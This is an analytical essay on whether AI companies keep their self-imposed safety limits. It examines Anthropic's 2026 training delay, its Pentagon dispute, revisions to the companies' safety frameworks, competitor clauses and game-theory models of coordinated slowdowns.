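Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

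Anthropic chose to delay, although the delay looks like an application of a rule. Amodei explained that the company had decided to require a higher standard than it met at the time, but it had set this standard only recently and could have chosen a lower one that it already met. Nothing in its published policy obliged it to wait. In August it had taken the view that its guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Nobody reading the policy could have predicted either that view or the delay.

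Anthropic's delay also came early, before the main expense of training the model. In the two-payment example, a company finds it easiest to refuse a project before the first payment, so this delay is weaker evidence than OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after training it. But Anthropic has also paused model launches. Lotz reports that Amodei lists these pauses among the company's voluntary safety practices.

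Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter thought an insider would blow the whistle if the pause were only a cover.

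A delay is stronger evidence that a company will keep to its limits when the company loses more by delaying. Suppose outsiders think a company is equally likely to be firm, and usually pause whenever its safeguards are behind, or opportunistic, and usually pause only when it would lose little. Both kinds of company would pause when they had little to lose, so seeing such a pause leaves the odds unchanged. Now suppose that when pausing would mean a large loss, a firm company would still pause nine times out of ten and an opportunistic one only twice. Seeing a company pause despite a large loss would raise the chance that it is firm from 50% to 82%.

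The best evidence that Anthropic made a real sacrifice is that it reassigned staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. If Anthropic had only been waiting for its chips to become available, it would have had little reason to do this.

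Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term cost to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced by circumstances. Both descriptions fit the record, so a rule would be more informative than another example.

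Anthropic announced one new rule, as a trial. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow a cycle in which each model helps build a stronger one with less and less human guidance. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

A fixed two-week wait leaves less room for argument than most thresholds, and it begins just when the new model would be most useful to Anthropic's researchers. But staff can plan around the wait, and Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. Anthropic also called the rule experimental, so it could drop the wait without breaking a promise.

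### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when Amodei announced the delay, and they rose roughly 7% when the market opened that morning. This first-day reaction is at least some evidence against the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down.

The rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay. Amodei's essay also covered his proposals for legislation, and there had been rumours over the weekend, unconfirmed by Anthropic, that it had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Investors may have taken these as a sign that its models were stronger than they had thought. A six-week delay would also do little harm by itself. If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, pushing them all back by six weeks lowers the company's value by about 1%, which other news could easily offset. The loss would be larger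 if rivals used the time to take customers, but shareholders apparently did not expect this on a scale that worried them.

Investors act as rescuers when they keep funding a company that has broken its limit. Anthropic had not broken one, so the share price cannot show how investors would respond to a breach. It also cannot show whether they would tolerate a year-long pause, which is closer to what Karnofsky feared the old policy would require. At most, it suggests that investors left Anthropic's executives free to delay briefly, and that an executive who refuses a short delay and blames shareholders will need better evidence.

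### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic faced much stronger pressure over how the US military could use its Claude models. It sought assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government can use to keep a supplier out of defence work. Anthropic kept its restrictions and went to court.

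Anthropic has had mixed results in court. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

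These restrictions differ somewhat from the other self-imposed limits, which apply until safeguards are good enough. But Anthropic kept to them even though this led the Pentagon, a customer, to harm its business. In the same year, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. It probably treated the two differently in part because it could still train models and sell them to others after refusing the Pentagon, while a long pause would have threatened its place among the leading developers. The restrictions also do not depend on a test of what the model can do, so Anthropic could not have relaxed them by finding that the model fell just under a threshold.

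Governments can rescue companies by excusing a breach of their limits, but here the government went further and penalised Anthropic for keeping to its limits. The appeals court majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, although a company needs some such ability to enforce any restriction after selling access. Other companies that want military contracts now have a reason to write fewer restrictions.

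## Does the record show limits going soft or rules being improved?

The companies that wrote the first AI safety thresholds in 2023 were guessing, because they were setting limits and requiring untried protections for models that nobody had built. Some of the guesses were bound to be wrong, and a company that finds a threshold in the wrong place should move it. Treating every revision as a softening counts good decisions as failures and may discourage companies from writing limits at all.

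Anthropic's security work may be an example of a guess that turned out wrong. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures to protect model weights, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make a very large file slow to steal. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky calls these limits a pretty good bet, but he worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from many small, unglamorous fixes that would have protected Anthropic against a wider range of attacks.

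Karnofsky argues for flexible rules because of problems like this one. The employees who care most about safety often do the work that a rule creates, so a bad rule can keep them busy with the wrong task. Staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may follow its wording and ignore its purpose. If a requirement hurts the business a lot and reduces risk only slightly, other employees may turn against safety work in general. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but he doesn't want every policy change to be hard.

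But the person who decides which reasons are bad usually works for the company. Karnofsky concedes that the flexibility that lets a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing. He relies on outsiders to compare what companies publish and embarrass those that do poor work. That requires outsiders to read the documents. When companies signed the Seoul pledges in 2024, the forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* complained that people paid almost no attention to the frameworks' content or to whether anyone followed them.

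How much flexibility is acceptable also depends on what a framework is for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish frameworks that help a company learn to manage risk from those that let outsiders hold it to account. Loose wording suits a company that is still experimenting, but it gives outsiders little to check. They conclude that the current frameworks work better for learning.

### Exceptions announced in advance

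A company can keep some flexibility without breaking its word if it announces the exceptions beforehand. In 2023, METR proposed an escape clause that would let a developer keep scaling if it believed other developers were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried every other way to prevent those risks, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

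Karnofsky defended conditional promises more generally in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He argued that people who disagree about whether serious danger is close can still agree on what a company should do if it arrives. He suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause for when a less careful developer was about to take the lead.

An announced exception has an advantage over an improvised one because outsiders can check whether its conditions hold. METR's version would also give the company a reason not to use it, since the company would have to admit publicly that its work was dangerous. But even an honest exception can weaken preparation. In the worked example with the two payments, the manager went ahead with a poor project once she put the chance of an excuse at 20%. Suppose a company enforces its limit strictly unless a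 rival is ahead with weaker safeguards, and its staff think there is a 30% chance of that. Softness is then 0.3, enough for the manager to go ahead even though nobody has abused the clause or means to.

Karnofsky now doubts that the public admission would do much. He expects that if a company invoked its escape clause in today's political climate, nobody would be alarmed, and other developers would conclude that they could scrap their own commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He also thinks staff would have struggled to work towards both the old policy's requirements and a more realistic plan. Anthropic therefore rewrote its policy instead of invoking the clause. Other developers may or may not draw a better lesson from the rewrite. GovAI worries that some will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments and offer too little in return.

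### Telling learning from softening

The timing of a change is one clue to its cause. A company can learn that a rule is flawed at any time, but it has more reason to relax a limit when a model is close to reaching it. A revision made well before a launch is therefore less suspicious than one made the week before. Timing is an imperfect clue, because people often discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to apply it.

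The direction of the changes matters too. A company that was guessing when it set its rules should later find that some were too strict and others too lax. If its errors were equally likely to go either way, eight corrections in a row would all loosen the rules only once in 256 times. In practice, counting changes isn't enough, because a company could surround one large relaxation with small improvements.

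It also helps to know whether the company published its reasons, with evidence that others can examine. Published reasons may still be self-serving, but critics can answer them. The last and most useful test is whether the company replaced what it removed with something that protects the public equally well, because this doesn't require guessing at motives.

The table applies these tests to four changes.

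| Change | Timing | Stricter changes alongside it | Published reasons | Equal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic doubles the interval between tests, 2024 | Just after a round of tests ran three days late | Staff must argue that a model is safely below each threshold | Yes | Possibly, if the tests improved |
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion, 2025 | Before any model had a High rating for it, as far as is known | A lower Critical threshold for hacking | Yes | No; OpenAI no longer has a level at which it must add safeguards before release |
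| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, 2026 | Before any model required a pause, though its leaders thought one might within two years | Risk reports and a path to outside review | Yes, at length | No; it must report the risk but need not stop |
| OpenAI reads its misalignment rule narrowly, 2026 | At the release of the model in question | It treats the model as High in hacking without proof | Yes, in the safety report | No; it lacked some of the safeguards |

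Anthropic's longer testing interval looks most like learning, because its staff had found that frequent deadlines produced worse tests. OpenAI's interpretation of its misalignment rule looks most like softening, because it came with the launch and exempted the company from work it had not finished.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is harder to classify, partly because a company can learn two kinds of things. It may learn that a danger is smaller than it feared, in which case it can relax a limit without exposing anyone to more risk than it originally accepted. Or it may learn that the limit is harder to keep than it expected, in which case the danger is still there. Most of Anthropic's reasons, such as competition and the lack of government help, were of the second kind. They may all be true, and Anthropic may have been right to act on them. But a failing state firm would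 also have told its ministry that its targets had turned out to be harder than anyone thought, and the theory of the soft budget constraint doesn't assume that such a firm is lying.

### What studies of many companies found

Individual disputes are an unreliable guide to the whole industry, because critics pick the cases that look worst. Three groups of researchers have compared many companies on a common scale.

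The twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had a median score of 18%. They calculated that a company combining the best practices from all twelve would score 54%. The low scores therefore can't all be due to the youth of the field, since better practices already appear in some of the frameworks. However, 16 of the 65 top marks went to companies outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they are under less pressure to carry them out. That would fit the record at Anthropic, which made its boldest promises about models that were still years away.

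Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could compare versions. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it said only that it might show some outside experts unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases to a statement that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind had defined one dangerous level of automated AI research partly by a number, for example a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Its next version referred to "historical rates" instead. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who reviews a decision.

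xAI's revision had the worst timing. Its February draft set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. xAI broke no formal promise, because it had labeled the earlier document a draft. But removing a threshold just after a model has crossed it is very suspicious, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes.

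This comparison is limited evidence of a trend because it covers only two companies. The researchers also set out to describe changes that weakened the text, so they cannot show whether either framework became weaker overall. Google has also added manipulation and misalignment to the risks it covers. The scores measure whether a framework mentions a practice, so a company could earn a good mark for a threshold set far too high. One researcher usually drafted each score and two others reviewed all of them, but the judgements are still subjective. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

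An older set of promises allows a rough check on whether companies do what they say. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

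A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements private. Some of the companies that scored zero on securing model weights hardly develop models. Other questions were easy to satisfy, such as whether a company "advances AI safety research". Wang and colleagues also scored the companies only once, so their results cannot show whether the companies' behaviour was improving or worsening, or whether they did anything they would not have done without the commitments. The results do show how little outsiders could confirm more than a year after most of the companies had signed.

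The most direct finding about pauses comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain limits. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release. Seven experts in AI and its governance chose their own weights for the indicators and graded the companies from A to F in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged their grades, and Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+.

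That finding has a narrower base than a panel of seven reviewers suggests, because the Future of Life Institute attributes the detailed criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to one reviewer. The complaint about OpenAI was that its framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Two months after the review's evidence cutoff, OpenAI restricted work on Astra under the same framework, so a clause that lets a company relax a limit doesn't prove that it will. Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, so they are not a neutral sample, though they may be right.

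The grades are also poor at detecting softening. Anthropic received a C+ both before and after it gave up its pause commitment, and it still ranked first for its safety framework, with a B−, but one reviewer thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". An average over dozens of practices can stay the same while a company removes the one promise that would have forced it to stop. To measure softening, researchers need to track particular limits over time.

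### Did people expect the limits to give way?

Even a complete list of relaxed limits would not show whether AI companies have soft limits in Kornai's sense, because that depends on what people expect. Economists have measured such expectations by asking firms' managers how likely they thought a rescue was. Researchers could similarly ask an AI company's staff how likely the company is to relax a limit if a model crosses it too early.

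Nobody appears to have published a survey of whether engineers at AI companies believe their companies' deadlines. The Future of Life Institute sends companies a questionnaire on topics such as whistleblowing, outside testing and safety teams, and five of the nine answered the latest one. But companies answer it officially, and a company is unlikely to report that its engineers don't believe its deadlines.

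Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted the outcome in July 2024. Gallagher quotes their argument that companies' scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that frontier AI companies depend on investors and suppliers of computing power, who would not pay for enormous training runs if safety promises might stop the company from selling the results. They concluded that even a company founded for safety would have to behave like one that maximises profit.

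Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Hermle and Leicht deserve credit for predicting this when many of Anthropic's own staff were describing the policy as binding. Their prediction was less accurate about how it would happen. Karnofsky needed about a year to change the policy, so the change did not come "easily", and Anthropic kept the expensive safeguards it had already built. The company also gave more weight to competition than to its investors. When it announced a training delay in November 2026, its shares rose. The prediction had no date or probability, so it is hard to say what would have counted against it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits the prediction poorly, but Hermle and Leicht could reply that the company gave up little by waiting for the next model.

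Forecasting sites publish probabilities, but they have seldom asked the right questions. In the Manifold market *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, traders at one point put the chance at 4%. A pause of any length before 2026 would count, as long as the company cited safety and stopped all training above some size.

It is tempting to conclude that almost nobody expected the limits to hold. But a company might also not pause because no model crossed a threshold too early. If pauses happen only when a limit comes due, then:

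chance of a pause = chance that a limit comes due × (1 − σ)

A forecast of 4% is consistent with either a firm limit or a very soft one. If traders thought there was a 5% chance of the limit coming due, the forecast implies that σ was 0.2, so they expected the company to keep its word four times out of five. If they thought the chance was 40%, it implies that σ was 0.9, so they expected the company to keep its word only one time in ten.

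A "yes" would have been just as ambiguous. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026, and a similar question about that year might well have counted the pause as a "yes". But OpenAI was responding to an accident, so that answer would have been little evidence of whether it keeps to its thresholds.

Another Manifold market, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments*, came closer. Traders bet on whether the security promises Anthropic had made by October 2023 would cause it to stop scaling for at least a month. One commenter thought it fairly likely that the company would find dangerous abilities, pause for a month or two, make a token improvement and carry on. They put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problem properly at only about 5%. This is one anonymous estimate, but it shows why anyone asking whether a company will pause should also ask what it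 has to achieve before it restarts.

More recently, FutureSearch's *Anthropic ASL-4 determination by May 2027* gave a 78% probability that Anthropic would report activating its next level of safeguards by that date. This forecast covers whether the company will need and announce stronger protections, but not what it would do if they were late.

### What insiders said

Statements by staff are closer to what Kornai had in mind, but they conflict. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, writes that he does not believe any frontier company will slow down significantly by itself because of a policy like that one. For long pauses, this amounts to a σ close to 1. He wrote this in February 2026, six months before OpenAI slowed its work on Astra. That slowdown lasted less than four weeks, so he could fairly say it was not significant.

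Other Anthropic employees had told Oliver Habryka that the company would pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Some of them may have believed it completely. Others may have repeated the official position to an outsider known to be critical. Remembered conversations can't distinguish the two groups, though a private survey could.

Habryka describes one consequence of people believing in a soft limit. He often argued with people who thought it vital for American companies to stay ahead of China. When he objected that China would simply steal the models, they answered that preventing theft must be achievable because Anthropic had promised to do it. In his view, these people planned around a protection that was never going to exist. Another commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, who had discussed the same security goals with funders and policy researchers,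 had never heard anyone cite Anthropic's policy as a reason for them. The effect may therefore have been confined to Habryka's circle. Even so, the economic theory tends to overlook this kind of harm. It concentrates on managers who expect a rescue, but here outsiders may have been harmed because they did not expect the limit to be relaxed.

People's memories of what they had expected became less useful as evidence once Anthropic had changed its policy, because people easily convince themselves that they saw a disappointment coming. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said, in a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, that he had never given the policy any credence, and a reader reasonably asked where he had said so beforehand. Expectations about future limits do seem to have fallen. Mowshowitz reports that many people now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety but to do nothing that would interfere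 much with its business. He gives no figures, and these people follow the subject far more closely than most customers or investors do.

This evidence only weakly supports the premise that everyone expects the limits to be relaxed. It comes from a few critics, some small markets and the recollections of people who were already arguing with each other. Before 2026, expectations seem to have been divided, with informed sceptics doubting that the limits would hold and many employees believing they would. Almost nothing is known about the expectations of the managers who decide how many engineers work on safeguards, although theirs matter most in the theory.

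The record lacks repeated estimates, made in advance, of how likely a company is to keep to a limit once it applies. Researchers could ask employees, investors and large customers how likely the company would be to wait if a new model crossed a threshold and the required safeguards were three months from ready. Employees would need anonymity, and many own shares that might bias their answers, but even biased answers would be informative if they changed over time. For instance, surveys of OpenAI's staff before and after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra could have shown whether that decision made people take the next limit more seriously.

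## Can one company's limit last if its rivals have none?

Holding back a dangerous model protects the public less if a rival soon releases a similar one, because attackers can use the rival's model instead. Paying customers can also switch to it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both address this problem, but with opposite defaults. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless a careless rival gives it a reason to lower them, while Anthropic may go ahead with a model unless it has a clear lead or its rivals are all being careful.

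### The competitor clauses

OpenAI wrote its clause in April 2025, and OpenAI was still linking to that version of the framework on 1 September 2026. The clause applies when another frontier developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, on four conditions:

1. It has "rigorously" confirmed what the rival has done.
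2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to back this up.

The second condition is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose a rival's model helps attackers in 90% of attempts and OpenAI's helps in 10%. If the two models fail independently, an attacker who tries both gets help 91% of the time. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards until its model helped in 50% of attempts, that figure would rise only to 95%. But if the rival then improved its safeguards to OpenAI's old standard, attackers would get help 55% of the time, compared with 19% if OpenAI had kept its original safeguards. The fourth condition would then require OpenAI to make its safeguards more protective than the rival's again, but the clause sets no deadline.

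Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The four conditions do not cover that judgement, although OpenAI says it will publish its reasoning for major releases.

Anthropic sets out its duties in an appendix to its policy. The table gives the July 2026 version.

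| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk | Yes, until it does |
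| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Any other situation | Nothing under this appendix | No, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

"Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that crossed only the biological threshold would not trigger either required delay. The last row also covers the very likely situation in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

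The two companies therefore treat missing information differently. If nobody knows how good a rival's safeguards are, OpenAI has to keep its own because it cannot confirm that the rival's are worse, while Anthropic does not have to wait because it lacks the strong evidence that would oblige it to.

### A two-company game

Suppose two companies each have a safety limit, and each must decide whether to hold to it or relax it before seeing what the other does. Each gets 3 if both hold and 1 if both relax. A company that holds alone gets 0, because it loses customers and the danger arrives anyway. The outcome depends on what a company gets by relaxing alone.

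| | Rival holds | Rival relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds | 3 | 0 |
| Company relaxes | 4 in one version, 2 in the other | 1 |

If a company gets 4 by relaxing its limit alone, the two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by relaxing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other keeps its limit, and 1 instead of 0 if the other relaxes. So both relax and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had kept their limits.

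If the payoff from relaxing alone is only 2, a company that expects its rival to hold will hold too, because the payoff when both hold is 3. It will relax only if it expects the rival to relax. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Let p be the probability that the rival holds. The expected payoff is 3p from holding and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from relaxing. Holding is better if p is more than 0.5, so each company keeps its limit only if it estimates that its rival's softness, σ, is below 0.5.

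Suppose one company promises to hold if the other does, and can see what the other has done before it acts. In the stag hunt, this leads both to hold. The rival gets 3 if it holds and 1 if it relaxes, so it holds. The first company then keeps its word, because breaking it would lower its payoff from 3 to 2.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival would also hold if it believed the promise, but it has no reason to believe it, because once the rival has held, the first company can get 4 by relaxing. This is the same commitment problem that weakens a company's promises to itself. A conditional promise alone can therefore get both companies to hold in the stag hunt, but the prisoner's dilemma requires something more, such as a penalty. If a company that relaxed alone were fined 2, it would get 2 instead of 4, and the dilemma would become a stag hunt.

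Repetition can also help a limit last. Suppose the companies face the same choice with every new model, and neither will ever hold again once the other has relaxed. By relaxing first, a company gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. If there is always a probability d of another round, it can expect d/(1 − d) more of them. Holding is better if the expected loss, 2d/(1 − d), is more than 1, so d must be above one third.

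The threat of retaliation seems enough to hold rivals to a shared limit, but only if a company that has been cheated can still retaliate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 call for a coordinated slowdown, warns that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". If AI models soon do most of the work of building their successors, a company that fell slightly behind might never catch up. The next decision to keep or break the limit could then be the last one that matters, in which case the threat of retaliation would deter nobody.

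Nobody has measured these payoffs, and companies' statements don't show whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. A company might say that it would slow down if others did because that is true, as in a stag hunt, or because it wants its rivals to believe it, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

### When companies misread each other

Retaliation also depends on companies judging each other's behaviour correctly. Suppose each company keeps to its limits unless it believes the other has broken its own, but each release carries a 10% chance of being mistaken for a breach. If a single mistake leads a company to relax for good, the chance that mutual restraint survives ten releases is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

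A company could plausibly mistake a rival's conduct for a breach of its safety limits. Outsiders still disagree about whether OpenAI broke its own rule with GPT-5.3-Codex, and they could only infer which model powered Google's Deep Think. A rival's executives would have had little more information, and they would also have had a motive to conclude that there was a breach.

If each company waited for a second apparent breach before responding, restraint would survive ten releases about 74% of the time, but a rival that knew this could cheat once without consequences. Cutting the chance of a mistake from 10% to 2% instead would raise survival to 82% without that drawback, which is one argument for letting outsiders verify what companies do. OpenAI's promise to confirm a rival's behaviour rigorously before responding should also reduce mistakes.

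Under Anthropic's appendix, the more likely mistake is failing to recognise that rivals are careful. Suppose Anthropic has four careful rivals, each with an 80% chance of convincing it that they have contained the risk. All four would succeed only 41% of the time. The rest of the time, Anthropic would be free to go ahead even though every rival was being as careful as it had hoped.

### Are competitor clauses honest or self-defeating?

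The clauses can be defended as an admission that companies would pay attention to their rivals anyway. OpenAI's clause at least obliges it to say when it is lowering its safeguards because of a competitor. Such clauses may also encourage restraint. A rival can see from OpenAI's clause that it may not keep any advantage it gains from weak safeguards, and from Anthropic's appendix that its own caution could oblige Anthropic to be careful too. Anthropic hopes such commitments will help companies avoid an "inadvertent" race to the bottom, provided the others can show they take safety seriously.

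Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out OpenAI's clause when it appeared. The main objection is that the company has announced in advance that it may relax its limit, and the pressure to do so is strongest when a rival has just released something dangerous. Staff and investors can therefore plan on the limit being relaxed.

Softness can also spread from one company to another. Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of relaxing a limit for their own reasons. If their limits are independent, each has a σ of 0.1. If every company treats any other's retreat as an excuse, each limit survives only when no company relaxes its limit for its own reasons, which happens 59% of the time, so each σ rises to 0.41. The manager with a poor project in the earlier example went ahead once σ reached 0.2, so linking the limits could be enough to make preparation collapse.

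OpenAI's clause is less dangerous than this, because OpenAI doesn't have to use it and must stay more careful than the rival that triggered it. If every company followed the same clause, none could be the first to relax its limits, since each would need a rival that was already less careful. But companies' frameworks are so uneven that at least one developer will probably have no such rule. That one developer would be enough to let the others start relaxing their limits, and its standards would then set the minimum for everyone else.

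### Should a careful company pause alone?

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that one company could pause immediately but would accomplish much less than a group. A lone pause, it says, would change which company led without starting the wider discussion the world needs. Anthropic had already argued, when it dropped its pause commitment, that careful developers who stopped would lose their ability to do safety research.

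How much a company loses by stopping alone depends on what it stops and for how long. A company that stopped training new models could still sell and study its existing ones, which probably costs much less than a large training run. It might lose some customers after a few months, but after several years it might have little income left and no access to the models that most needed studying.

A company could also warn others more effectively with a costly pause than with a report. Suppose a rival puts the chance of serious danger at 20%. The company might publish a warning 90% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it isn't, because warnings also attract attention and customers. A warning would then raise the rival's estimate only to 27%. But if the company would make a costly pause 60% of the time when the danger is real and only 5% of the time when it isn't, a pause would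 raise the estimate to 75%. A rival that worried might decide that relaxing alone was worth 2 to it instead of 4, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

For this to work, the company has to show people what frightened it. If it says only that its safeguards are inadequate, others will look for a commercial motive. But publishing convincing evidence may help rivals build the same thing. Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that the evidence matters more than the pause. When OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, Anthropic did not follow. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the break-in at Hugging Face as one of two reasons he now thought companies should slow down. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

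In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) applies the argument about warnings to countries. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the concern is serious. Negotiators would then try to agree on an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to it. Amodei wrote in his November essay that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

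### Calls to slow down together

Anthropic's June call was a conditional promise. The company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. Its main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design and build their own successors. Anthropic said this had not happened yet, but as of May its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems.

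Anthropic said a pause would require several well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same circumstances, and each to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from GovAI, would use failed tests for dangerous capabilities as the trigger. Checking may be the harder part. Anthropic pointed out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that arms-control inspections took decades to build up.

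The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported that no other company had agreed to the pause. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's call was genuine. He saw "zero chance" of a slowdown and said Elon Musk would never agree to one.

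A Chinese analysis, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares three days before calling for the pause and released two new models five days after. Both actions are consistent with a promise to slow down if others do. But the promise required nothing of Anthropic until others slowed down, so making it was poor evidence that Anthropic would keep it. The analysis also gave two reasons to doubt that a pause could work in practice. Developers might produce several generations of models while governments negotiated, and eight US technology firms had just agreed to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, where outsiders would find it harder to monitor.

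OpenAI had published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) two days before Anthropic's call. In it, OpenAI argued that no single company should decide how fast AI advances and that democratic governments must set the rules. OpenAI wanted US law to require a federal evaluation of the most capable models before release. The evaluators could recommend protections but could not block a release, and if they missed their deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. This would give rivals better information about each other, but it would not stop any company from relaxing its limits alone. The proposal was therefore better suited to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma.

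In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. In a stag hunt, where each company is better off holding back only if the others do too, such knowledge is useful in itself. A company that learns how many people at its rivals share its concern has more reason to expect those rivals to hold back.

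Amodei's September essay set out three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its commitments. Anthropic committed to this step alone. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes cooperation difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe.

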